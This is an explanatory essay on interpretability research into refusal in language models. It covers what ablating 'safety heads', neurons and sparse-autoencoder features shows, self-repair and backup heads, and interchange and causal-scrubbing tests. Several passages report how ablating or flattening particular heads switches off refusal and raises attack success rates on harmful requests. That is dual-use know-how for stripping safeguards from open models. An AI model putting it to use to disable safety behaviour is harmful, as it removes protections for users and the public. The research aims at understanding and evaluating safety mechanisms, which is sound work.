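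In a real model, we aren't told which component is Y. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads as well as its MLP neurons, so finding the ones that feed X is a substantial task. The two roles missing from the table could also be mistaken for ones in it. If every test request uses the same chat format, a component that reads the format will have nearly the same output each time and look like X in B. A component that summarises requests for many purposes will have different outputs for harmful and harmless ones, and could look like X in A or C. Real components can also partly take over from one another after an ablation, which the toy leaves out.

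### The howling radio and the Donkey Kong transistor

Brain researchers met this problem long before anyone ablated an attention head. The British psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated it with a radio in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006. If removing a part makes a radio howl, the part wasn't necessarily a howl suppressor. The remaining parts form a different system. They still work, but each works differently because its surroundings have changed, and together they now produce the howl.

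Gregory thought that many neurologists reasoned in this faulty way when damage to part of the brain produced a symptom. He recalled making the point in his first paper, for an early cybernetics meeting at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He accepted that functions such as vision and memory have rough locations in the brain, but he objected to inferring what each part does from the effects of removing it.

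In the refusal experiments, the harmful answer corresponds to the howl. It comes from the model that remains after X is removed, so it does not by itself show that X suppressed harmful answers. Yin and colleagues' "refusal suppression heads" have the kind of name Gregory warned about, since removing them makes refusals more common. But the evidence for this name is stronger than in the radio example, because Yin and colleagues chose the heads by measuring what each one writes before removing them.

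Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of reasoning on the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings are known. The 6502 and its near-twin, the 6507, ran early home machines such as the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out its wiring and built a simulation that tracks the state of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, like three behaviours of an animal. They disabled the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in the "on" position, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game.

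Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A further 200 were each necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. (The published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results alone that someone has discovered a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding numbers, and none of them is specialised for any game. A game may need a particular transistor in order to start, but we can learn little from that about what the transistor does, and the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games.

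The 186 transistors are the most instructive for research on refusal because their effects look specific: disabling any one of them stops one game and leaves the other two running. Zhou and colleagues reason the same way when they infer, from small losses on five general tests, that their heads are primarily responsible for safety. But five tests cover only a little of what a language model can do, and the same is true of three games for a processor.

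Recording a component's activity as well as removing it still doesn't show what the component computes. Jonas and Kording found some transistors whose activity strongly tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. They knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed were not directly related to that brightness. They note that a neuron in the brain can seem tuned to a quantity whether it calculates that quantity or sits upstream or downstream of the calculation. Similarly, in mechanism C of the toy, X's output tracks harmfulness perfectly and removing X stops refusal, but Y detects the harmfulness.

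The comparison with a processor has limits. The damage in the refusal experiments is much more selective, since a model without a safety head can still write fluent answers, whereas a processor that can't draw a single frame has failed completely. Training may also produce components that are more specialised than transistors, such as the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which have a fairly definite function. The microprocessor study shows that inferring a component's role from the effect of removing it can go badly wrong even when researchers have complete access to a machine, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in language models.

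Jonas and Kording also say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running at the time. Better theories would have helped too, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them. In research on refusal, prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful give some of that control, and a definite hypothesis about what X computes would serve as the theory.

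"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" discusses one standard for understanding a part: describing its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it. Olah and colleagues met something like this standard when they built a curve detector by hand. Knowing which transistors Donkey Kong needs would not help anyone build a replacement for one of them.

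### The case for ablation as explanation

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the history of head ablation and defend it as a source of faithful explanations. They call an explanation faithful if it correctly identifies what the model uses, which is different from a circuit's faithfulness score.

Kadem and Zheng mainly criticize an older practice, in which researchers explained a model's output by looking at which words its heads attended to. A head may attend to the words a person would consider relevant and still have no influence on the output, and ablation can reveal this. They argue that if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing causally. A faithful explanation should also get the size of the effects right, so that removing the parts identified as important does substantial damage and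 removing the others does little.

This is a good defence of line 2. An ablation can show whether a head matters at all, which a picture of attention can't. The result can also generalize to examples that weren't used to choose the heads. In Huang's experiment, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). An ablation may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which heads to protect or study first.

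However, an importance ranking can meet this standard of faithfulness without any description of what each component does. In each of the three toy models, someone could correctly report that X is important and predict that removing it will stop refusal. Ablation can provide an explanation if that means a list of the parts that matter, but the list leaves out most of what is needed to explain how the model gets from a request to a refusal.

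Kadem and Zheng also treat successful control as evidence that researchers understand a mechanism. They describe work in which researchers labelled heads by the words that best matched their outputs, then reduced toxic text by suppressing the heads related to toxicity. Control alone does not show understanding, because anyone who can set X to zero can switch off refusal in all three toy models, including the one where X carries no information about the request. In the toxicity work, the evidence about the heads' role comes from the match between their outputs and particular words. Suppressing the heads adds evidence that those outputs affect how toxic the text is.

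Kadem and Zheng concede much of this in their review. They write that a head may have several functions, and that if researchers can't isolate them, "ablation tells us the head is important but not what function it serves". They also accept that current methods mainly test whether a component is necessary, and don't prove that it is the sole or complete explanation. But in their conclusion they write "Intervention reveals function", which is a stronger claim than those passages support.

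Interventions did reveal what X does in the toy, but only when the rival accounts of X predicted different results. Hu and colleagues recommend designing experiments for which the accounts' predictions differ. Researchers should first state the operation they think a component performs, then work out where and when the effects of a change should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. For example, if X detects harm, its output should change when a request is about making a bomb instead of a pie, and stay much the same when only the chat format changes. Neither prediction follows from the fact that removing X stops refusal.

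## When does a removal test mislead?

Removing a component replaces its normal output with something else and changes the input to every later component. The replacement can therefore break refusal by itself, even if the model could have refused without the component. Later components can also compensate for the loss, so refusal can survive even when the removed component normally contributes a lot to it.

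### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers usually replace the component's output with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation), or its output on a randomly chosen text (resample ablation).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They start from two matched prompts and measure how far a replacement moves the component from its output on one prompt towards its output on the other:

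dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement, m is the midpoint between the component's normal outputs on the two prompts, and Δ is its output on the other prompt minus its output on the prompt under test. A dose of 1 leaves the component's output unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the output from the other prompt. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two outputs, so it carries no information about which prompt the model received.

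Suppose (with invented numbers) that a component writes 5 on a harmful request and 3 on the matching harmless one, and that we measure dose on a scale where the harmful value is 1 and the harmless value is −1. On the harmful request, mean ablation over an even mixture of the two puts in 4, a dose of 0. Resampling puts in 5 or 3, a dose of 1 or −1, depending on the draw. Zero ablation gives a dose of −4, well beyond anything a harmless request would produce. Later components have only received values between 3 and 5 from this one, so their reaction to 0 may reveal little about how they normally use it. Zeroing can even make the request look more harmful. If the component wrote 1 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones, zero would be a dose of 2, twice that of the harmful request itself.

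Mean ablation avoids the worst of this, but it is neutral only on average. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the medians were almost exactly 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs on one head and 8% on the other. This tends to happen when a component's outputs on the two prompts are nearly equal, because Δ is then small. The average may still be an ordinary value for the component, but replacing the output with it changes much more than the difference between the two prompts.

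The choice of texts to average over also matters. In their study of the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template to preserve the grammar. The test sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

Resampling at least uses values the component really produces, but a single draw may change nothing. If the pool is half harmful requests and half harmless ones, about half the draws for a harmful request will come from another harmful request. Drawing only from harmless requests would solve this, and using a matched harmless request turns the test into an interchange test.

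### Flattened attention and shrunken output

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest sign that the replacement matters for refusal. They compared flattening a head's attention with shrinking its output to almost nothing, which is close to zero ablation. The table shows how much each method raised the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful requests when they ablated one to five heads.

| Model and choice of heads | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
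|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, chosen for a whole set of requests | +0.58 to +0.72 | −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, chosen for each request | +0.28 to +0.66 | +0.03 to +0.45 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, chosen for a whole set of requests | +0.09 to +0.41 | +0.04 to +0.16 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, chosen for each request | +0.17 to +0.35 | +0.08 to +0.17 |

In the top row, flattening a head's attention breaks refusal, but shrinking its output hardly does. Shrinking removes nearly everything the head writes, including anything it has extracted from the request, so it should also break refusal if refusal depended on that information. Flattening may therefore do its damage through what it causes the head to write. Suppose that a head normally attends to a token from which it writes almost nothing. Shrinking this head would change very little. Flattening it would add an average of the whole prompt to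 the residual stream, a signal that later layers might never have received from that head in training. Refusal would then fail because of this disturbance, and the head's normal output would have little to do with it.

That inference holds only if both ablation methods were applied to the same heads, and they probably weren't. Ships scores a head by ablating it, so each method produces its own ranking. On Llama, the two methods' ten highest-scoring heads barely overlapped. The top row therefore seems to compare different heads as well as different ablations, and we can't tell from it which difference explains the gap.

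The second row gives a reason to suspect the choice of heads. When the team chose heads separately for each request, shrinking one head raised Llama's ASR by 0.03 and 0.07 on the two sets, but shrinking three raised it by 0.41 and 0.32. The dataset version of Ships may pick the wrong heads when it relies on shrinking, because it selects heads that cause any large change in the top-layer activations.

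Zhou and colleagues think the contrast supports their view that safety heads extract information, because a head with flat attention can no longer pick out malicious content. They also suggest that models contain redundant parameters, so a head's influence may persist after ablation and some safety heads may wrongly appear unimportant. They note that flattening identified heads more consistently across datasets than shrinking did.

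Neither idea explains why flattening would do more damage than shrinking to the same head, though both are plausible. Shrinking destroys the extracted information at least as thoroughly, and a redundant copy elsewhere in the model should help equally in both cases. The results for Vicuna are also less clear. On one of the two sets of requests, flattening heads chosen for the whole set raised its ASR by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.13 for shrinking them.

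The obvious next experiment is to test both methods on the same fixed list of heads, and also to replace those heads' outputs with their values from matched harmless requests. If only flattening stopped refusal, the disturbance it introduces would be the likely cause. If all three interventions stopped refusal, the case that refusal depends on what the heads normally output would be much stronger.

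Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the conclusion can depend on the replacement. Zhou and colleagues replaced the aligned model's attention parameters with those of the base model, from before safety training, and the model remained nearly as safe. Certain heads therefore matter a great deal to refusal when the comparison is flat attention, but what the heads gained in safety training seems to matter very little. These results can both be true, but a list of safety heads would reflect only the first.

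### Controls for a removal test

Even with a sensible replacement, an effect may not be unusual. Altering almost any neuron changes a model's output a little, and a researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant neurons at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about 50 to pass by chance.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handled these problems better than most earlier work on refusal. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They use "neurons" to mean single channels of the attention output as well as parts of MLP blocks.

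The researchers first used a probe to find neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average over safe requests and measured how much less likely the model became to start its reply with a refusal. This tests what would have happened if the neuron had responded as it does to a safe request. To check that the replacement was not abnormal, they also measured the length of the residual-stream vector after patching a single neuron. Across all ten models, it stayed within 0.5% of its normal value on average.

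For comparison, the team gave the same treatment to 300 control neurons from outside the list of candidates, spread across the layers in the same proportions. Each candidate's score was

z = (its average effect − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls' effects

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests then limited the expected share of false discoveries among the neurons that passed to 5%. Between 48 and 130 neurons passed in each model. Ablating them together lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests of the same kind and by 2 to 21 points on a separate collection. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results.

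This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to refusal, though the controls have limits. The correction assumes that the controls' effects follow a normal distribution, so too many neurons would pass if extreme effects were more common than that distribution predicts. The controls also came from neurons that had not passed the probe's screening. A more demanding comparison would use neurons that respond just as strongly to some other difference between requests, such as their topic.

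The measure of refusal can also mislead. Li and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the first word of the reply, so some of those neurons might influence the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. To check, they counted stock refusal phrases and had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal. In Qwen3.5-9B, ablation reduced stock phrases by 30.5 percentage points but judged refusals by only 7.5, so it mostly changed how the model worded its refusals. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the reductions were 22.5 and 21 points, which suggests that ablation there affected the decision itself.

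### A component that matters but scores zero

The opposite error is to dismiss a component because removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model refuses when the total reaching its final step is at least 2. On harmful requests, component X writes 3, and component Z writes 3 minus whatever X writes. On harmless requests, both write 0.

| Change on a harmful request | X writes | Z writes | Total | Result |
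|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| X set to zero | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| Z set to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Suppose component X supplies the whole refusal signal in normal use, and component Z replaces it when X is removed. The model can't refuse without at least one of them, but removing either one alone leaves refusal intact, so both get an importance score of zero. Z is even harder to find because it writes nothing on any ordinary request. Someone who tested one component at a time would discard both and conclude that refusal happens somewhere else.

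In self-repair, other components change after an ablation and restore part of the lost behaviour. In 2023, researchers patching Llama-2-7b-chat found six heads that could start a refusal, but the model still refused firmly after they tried to suppress those heads. Self-repair could explain this. It might also be one reason ablating a single head tends to have less effect in larger models.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

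Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had found every name mover head in GPT-2 small. They ablated the three they had found and expected the model to fail, but the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%. They then searched again with those three heads ablated, and gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest direct effects.

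These eight heads were already active in the normal model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the subject's name. The team guessed that the backups might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to search for such heads. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that single component in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. No refinement of an ordinary importance score can solve this. Their method instead measures each candidate twice, before and after removing a chosen set of primary components S:

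score of u = size of u's ablation effect with S removed − size of u's ablation effect with S present

In the toy model, suppose S contains only X. Removing Z doesn't change the total while X is present but changes it by 3 once X is gone, so Z scores 3. A component scores 0 if it has no connection to refusal, or if removing it has the same effect with and without X.

The team tested the method on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as S. They measured how often a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best score that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Because only 8 of the 141 candidates were known backups, even this ranking placed some other heads near the top.

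Three further checks make the result more convincing:

- **Other sets of heads:** Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in the amount of damage their removal caused. They kept 16. Removing these sets gave an average ranking score of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.
- **Freezing:** After removing the name movers, the team held the known backups at their normal outputs, which blocks any compensation but keeps what the heads usually contribute. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.57.
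- **Rescaling:** A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so deleting one component can amplify the others. When the team kept the scale fixed, the ranking score rose to 0.983. Rescaling had therefore not created the result.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The team tried twelve other cases across four kinds of mechanism and compared the scores with direct measurements of how much repair each head did. The two agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. The method also needs a primary set to start from, which for refusal would be a list of safety heads. If that list were wrong, the search would find backups for the wrong heads.

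### Backups or a proportional response?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in much apparent self-repair, the "backup" responds to the removed component as it always does, rather than switching on when something fails.

In the toy model, Z follows a proportional rule, writing more when X writes less. Suppose Z instead followed a switching rule, writing 3 if X falls below 1 and nothing otherwise. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish these rules because they give the same output when X writes 3 and when X writes 0. They differ only in between. If a researcher sets X to 1.5, the proportional Z also writes 1.5 and the model still refuses, whereas the switching Z writes nothing and the model answers.

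Ahmad and colleagues therefore applied several doses to the components they were disturbing. In four language models, they studied how the model judges whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The team altered these core neurons by different amounts and measured the contribution of other neurons and directions in later computation. A straight line described most of the results:

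contribution = a + γ × dose

The team calls a component a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, meaning that it supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core signal weakens. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at intermediate doses, depending on the model. The size of the slopes also tended to match how closely the core's output aligned with what each direction reads, which the team could calculate from the weights without ablation.

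A removal test can understate a component's importance when another component counteracts it. Suppose component X adds 4 towards refusal and component W always adds minus half of X's output, for a total of 2. Removing X also reduces W's output to zero, so the total falls by only 2 even though X contributed 4 and no other component has replaced that contribution.

The team found similar behaviour in the indirect-object circuit. A change to two of the name movers could reach ten later heads. Seven of these responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest, with a slope seven times the next largest, was one of the negative name movers, which push down the name that the name movers push up. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one followed a curve, which straightened once the team also controlled the strongest negative name mover.

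This fits what Gong and colleagues measured. They describe the backup heads as dormant, but together these heads already added 0.57 to the correct name's lead in the normal model, and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their wording suggests. Conditional co-ablation finds components whose importance grows when others are missing, and testing a range of doses shows how those components respond.

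A circuit should include proportional components because they are part of the mechanism the undamaged model uses, whereas a true switch belongs in an account of what the model does when damaged.

Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out real switches. Their evidence covers only one true-or-false task and the indirect-object task, and the intermediate doses show a smooth response but do not exclude every other smooth curve. They suggest that ablating a refusal signal might release safety counterweights in the same way, but they did not test this conjecture.

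### Refusal features that stay silent until others are gone

Two studies have found signs of hidden redundancy in refusal itself. Li and colleagues searched for safety neurons in three rounds, holding the neurons they had already confirmed at their safe averages before each new search. They found only 38% to 78% of the final set in the first round, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76 neurons in the first round, 22 in the second and 7 in the third.

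The team treats the neurons it found later as backups that the earlier ones had masked. Some probably are, but others may have narrowly missed the threshold the first time and passed when the team refitted the probe and measured new controls. The team could separate the two groups by comparing each later neuron's effect before and after disabling the earlier ones, as conditional co-ablation does for heads.

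In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked at features instead of heads or neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express the residual stream as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. They searched for features that stopped refusal when ablated together, and ended up with 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B-it and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

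Most of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them. Ablating a feature that is already at zero should do nothing. Yet when the team left the inactive features out of the ablation, Llama answered 372 of the 861 harmful requests, down from about 600, and Gemma answered 103, down from about 280. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then sustain refusal unless they are ablated too.

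That explanation fits the numbers well, but it doesn't show that the silent features are a second harm detector. After the team ablated Llama's active features, 74% of the silent ones became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a feature that becomes active on the opening marker can't be detecting that the request is harmful. It may supply a constant signal that later components need, or its activation may be a side effect of disturbing a token that every later token can attend to. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, so some of them could carry information about the request.

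The team also forced these features to high values at the opening marker while asking the models harmless questions. Gemma's responses described meditation as potentially harmful at lower settings and as illegal at higher ones, where the model refused to answer. Llama produced garbled sentences containing "no". The features can evidently push Gemma towards refusal, although a feature forced to an unusual value may not act as it does when it becomes active after an ablation.

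As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features. This stopped no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma, so the number of ablated features alone can't explain the result. But they did not match the random sets by how much ablating them disturbed the model, whereas Gong and colleagues did this for their sets of heads. A matched comparison would show whether the silent features become active because refusal features are missing or because the residual stream has changed a great deal.

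## How can one show what a safety head or neuron computes?

A careful ablation can establish that refusal depends on what a head normally writes. To say what the head computes, researchers must also identify the input that drives it, the operation it performs, and the output it writes, and predict what it will do on inputs that nobody used to find it. For example, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to the name that appears only once and copy it, whatever the name is.

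The claim "this head detects harm" describes only the head's input, and only roughly. A fuller claim might be that, at the last token before the reply, the head attends to the object of the request, picks up whether the request is harmful, and writes a vector that makes the model more likely to refuse. If the researchers found the head using English requests about weapons, the fuller claim also implies that the head will respond in the same way to requests about fraud or requests in French. Each of these details can be tested and could turn out to be false.

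### Three candidate roles and eight prompts

Suppose ablating a head stops refusal. The head may track whether the request is harmful, whether it contains an alarming word such as "kill", or whether the text is in the model's chat format. Many sets of test requests can't distinguish these explanations, because the harmful requests tend to contain alarming words and all the requests use the same format.

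Testing the head on four requests, each with and without the chat format, can distinguish these explanations. The verb in each request is either alarming or not, and the object makes the request either harmful or harmless. The table gives the head's expected response under each explanation.

| Request | Chat format | If it tracks harm | If it tracks alarming words | If it tracks the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
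| How do I kill my neighbour? | Yes | High | High | High |
| How do I kill my neighbour? | No | High | High | Low |
| How do I turn off my neighbour's oxygen supply? | Yes | High | Low | High |
| How do I turn off my neighbour's oxygen supply? | No | High | Low | Low |
| How do I kill the lights? | Yes | Low | High | High |
| How do I kill the lights? | No | Low | High | Low |
| How do I turn off the lights? | Yes | Low | Low | High |
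| How do I turn off the lights? | No | Low | Low | Low |

A real study would need many requests of each kind, since an oxygen supply differs from a light in more than one way. The head's responses might also match none of the columns. If it responded only to harmful requests in the chat format, for example, it might be moving information about harm to one of the format's tokens.

### What the head attends to and what it writes

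The easiest test is to run all eight prompts and record where the head attends or, for a neuron, how active it is. Attention can sometimes rule out a role. Later words can't affect the vector at "kill", so it is the same in "How do I kill my neighbour?" and "How do I kill the lights?" if both prompts use the same format. A head that attends almost entirely to "kill" in both must write almost the same output for both, so it can't be distinguishing the harmful request from the harmless one. If the head attends to the object of the request, or attends to "kill" much more in the harmful case, it could still be tracking harm.

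Researchers can then use the weights to work out what the component writes. They pass the vector at an attended token through a head's value-output matrices, or read a neuron's output vector from the weights. They can compare the result with a direction whose meaning they already know, or multiply it by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. The second method is called a vocabulary projection.

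A component that makes "Sorry" more likely probably helps choose the wording of the refusal, but one that supplies a harm signal to later components may not favour any recognisable words. An uninformative projection onto the vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that an early component plays no role in refusal. It is stronger evidence for a component in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

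### Swapping outputs between prompts

Neither test shows that the model uses the information, so the next step is an interchange test. This test runs the request about the oxygen supply in the chat format, but replaces the head's output with its output on one of the other prompts. The three explanations predict different effects on the refusal score (the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure").

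| Prompt that supplies the new output | If it tracks harm | If it tracks alarming words | If it tracks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill my neighbour?", in the format | No change | Rises | No change |
| "How do I turn off the lights?", in the format | Falls | No change | No change |
| The oxygen request, without the format | No change | No change | Falls |

The score matters here because if a model already refuses, its refusal can't reveal the rise in the first row. Researchers should also repeat the swaps with requests they didn't use to form the explanations. Even if every result favoured the harm explanation, the head might still relay a harm signal rather than detect harm itself.

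### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test a whole hypothesis about a model by swapping activations. Researchers state which parts of the model matter for a behaviour, what each part represents and how the parts feed into one another. A program then works backwards from the model's output. For each part that supposedly matters, it randomly picks another input for which the hypothesis gives that part the same value, and uses the part's activation from that input. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should leave the model's performance unchanged.

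If the invented head tracks harm, swapping its outputs on "kill the lights" and "turn off the lights" should not change the refusal score. If the head tracks alarming words instead, the swap will change the score, which is evidence against the harm hypothesis.

Redwood Research applied the method to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. The usual simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised account recovered 86%, for example by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. Induction heads are among the best-understood components in language models, so a one-line description of a safety head probably leaves out a lot.

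In later comments, the team was less optimistic about the method. They admitted they were confused about how to interpret these percentages, and they thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy.

A hypothesis can also pass because it is too cautious. If someone claims that the head tracks harm, alarming words and the format all at once, that claim rules out most swaps, so the test is unlikely to expose a mistake. It helps to look for the simplest hypothesis that still passes.

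Causal abstraction also tests swaps that should change the output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) compare a network with a simple algorithm it might be following. In one example, the task is to answer "true" if two pairs of shapes both match or both don't. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. If the first pair is two pentagons and the second is a triangle and a square, it answers "false" because only one pair matches. If the network follows this algorithm, its answer should change to "true" when the neurons that supposedly record whether the second pair matches are given their values from an input whose second pair is two triangles. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

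This number can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever one head is active, and that head responds to alarming words. We test the hypothesis that it responds to harm, using only "How do I kill my neighbour?" and "How do I turn off the lights?" in the chat format. The accuracy is 100%, because the harmful request is also the one with the alarming word. If we add the oxygen request and "How do I kill the lights?", the accuracy falls to 50%. Redwood Research warns of the same problem in causal scrubbing, which can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

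Both methods also require researchers to think of the right hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses might miss the actual structure.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The head might also track the model's decision to refuse, a fourth possibility that the grid leaves out. In a model that refused every harmful request and nothing else, this would look exactly like tracking harm. To tell the two apart, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

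Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such requests to study three chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. (This is a different team from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who trained safety neurons alone.) They examined the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat format, just before the reply. At each token, they measured whether a wrongly handled request looked more like a typical refusal or a typical answer:

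s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

Here h is the vector for the request being tested, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it refused mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the chat format, requests instead grouped mostly by whether the model refused them.

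The team then tested what these differences do. They computed a harmfulness direction from the averages at the end of the request and a refusal direction from the averages at the end of the format. Adding either direction to harmless requests, at the layer where it worked best, made Llama 3 refuse nearly all of them. To distinguish the directions' effects, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests pushed the model towards "Certainly", the wrong answer, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

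The test is well designed because the two directions have similar effects on ordinary requests but opposite effects here. The refusal direction may simply favour negative replies, but that would still fit the team's view that it carries surface signals of refusal and doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

The separation seems fairly general, although its details vary. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most in the late layers. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the representations of wrongly refused harmless requests overlapped with those of requests the model answered. This matches what Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the request but not what they found at the end of the format, so the result may depend on the position, layer and model.

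Researchers could alter a safety head and then ask the model the same question about harm. If the model stopped refusing but still said that the request could cause harm, the head could not be its only source of information about harm. The head would more likely affect how the model acts on that information.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used interchange tests to find out what information refusal depends on. The main experiment took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped increasingly large portions of the model's representation of moral content between the requests in each pair, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model OLMo-3. The model's moral judgements changed more as the portion grew, but swapping a single harm direction changed refusal about as much as swapping the whole three-dimensional representation. This suggests that refusal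 uses information about harm and little of the other moral content.

This is only part of the answer, because about three quarters of what refusal depended on lay outside the moral representation. In a Llama model, refusal depended instead on broader moral content, and the evidence for a Qwen model was inconclusive. Researchers therefore can't assume that a role they establish in one model family will hold in another.

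### Are safety heads feature extractors?

Zhou and colleagues call their safety heads "feature extractors". As a claim about the heads' role, this term names an operation but does not specify the features, the output or any prediction about new kinds of request.

In their most informative experiment on this question, Zhou and colleagues replaced a safety-trained Llama's attention parameters with those of its base model, and the resulting model was nearly as safe as the original. They conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pre-training, the initial training on ordinary text.

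A head that specialises in refusing is of little use in a model before safety training. If the hybrid's heads supply what is needed for refusal, they probably extract something more general, such as the topic or purpose of a request, and other parts of the model learned to act on it during safety training.

Evidence from OLMo-3 fits this division of labour. Reblitz-Richardson found that after 1,000 pre-training steps, the model's moral representation already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its final pre-trained form, and this later rose to 0.999. But the refusal direction in the finished chat model had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. Random directions with matched statistics rarely exceeded 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor, but safety training and the other later stages seem to have built most of the refusal signal.

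The result of the swap has other possible explanations. Safety training may have changed the attention parameters so little that restoring them made no difference. Refusal may also depend less on attention in the hybrid than in the original. To check, researchers could flatten the same heads' attention in the hybrid and, separately, run an interchange test on them. If refusal failed in both tests, it would have to depend on something the pre-trained heads supply. The prompt grid could help identify what that is, because a general feature extractor should respond to the requests in much the same way in the base model.

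### Safety neurons that promote food words and brackets

The evidence on neurons is more puzzling. Chen and colleagues projected ten of the top safety neurons in Llama 2 onto the vocabulary, and none of the leading tokens related to safety. One neuron promoted food words, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. Earlier work on toxicity, by contrast, had found vectors associated with toxic words. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training covers more than toxicity and probably relies on more complex mechanisms.

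These neurons might affect refusal through later components, but most of the ten are in the last quarter of the model's layers, which leaves few later layers for them to act through. Some may have no particular connection with harm, since the change score can also pick out neurons that affect an answer's tone or layout.

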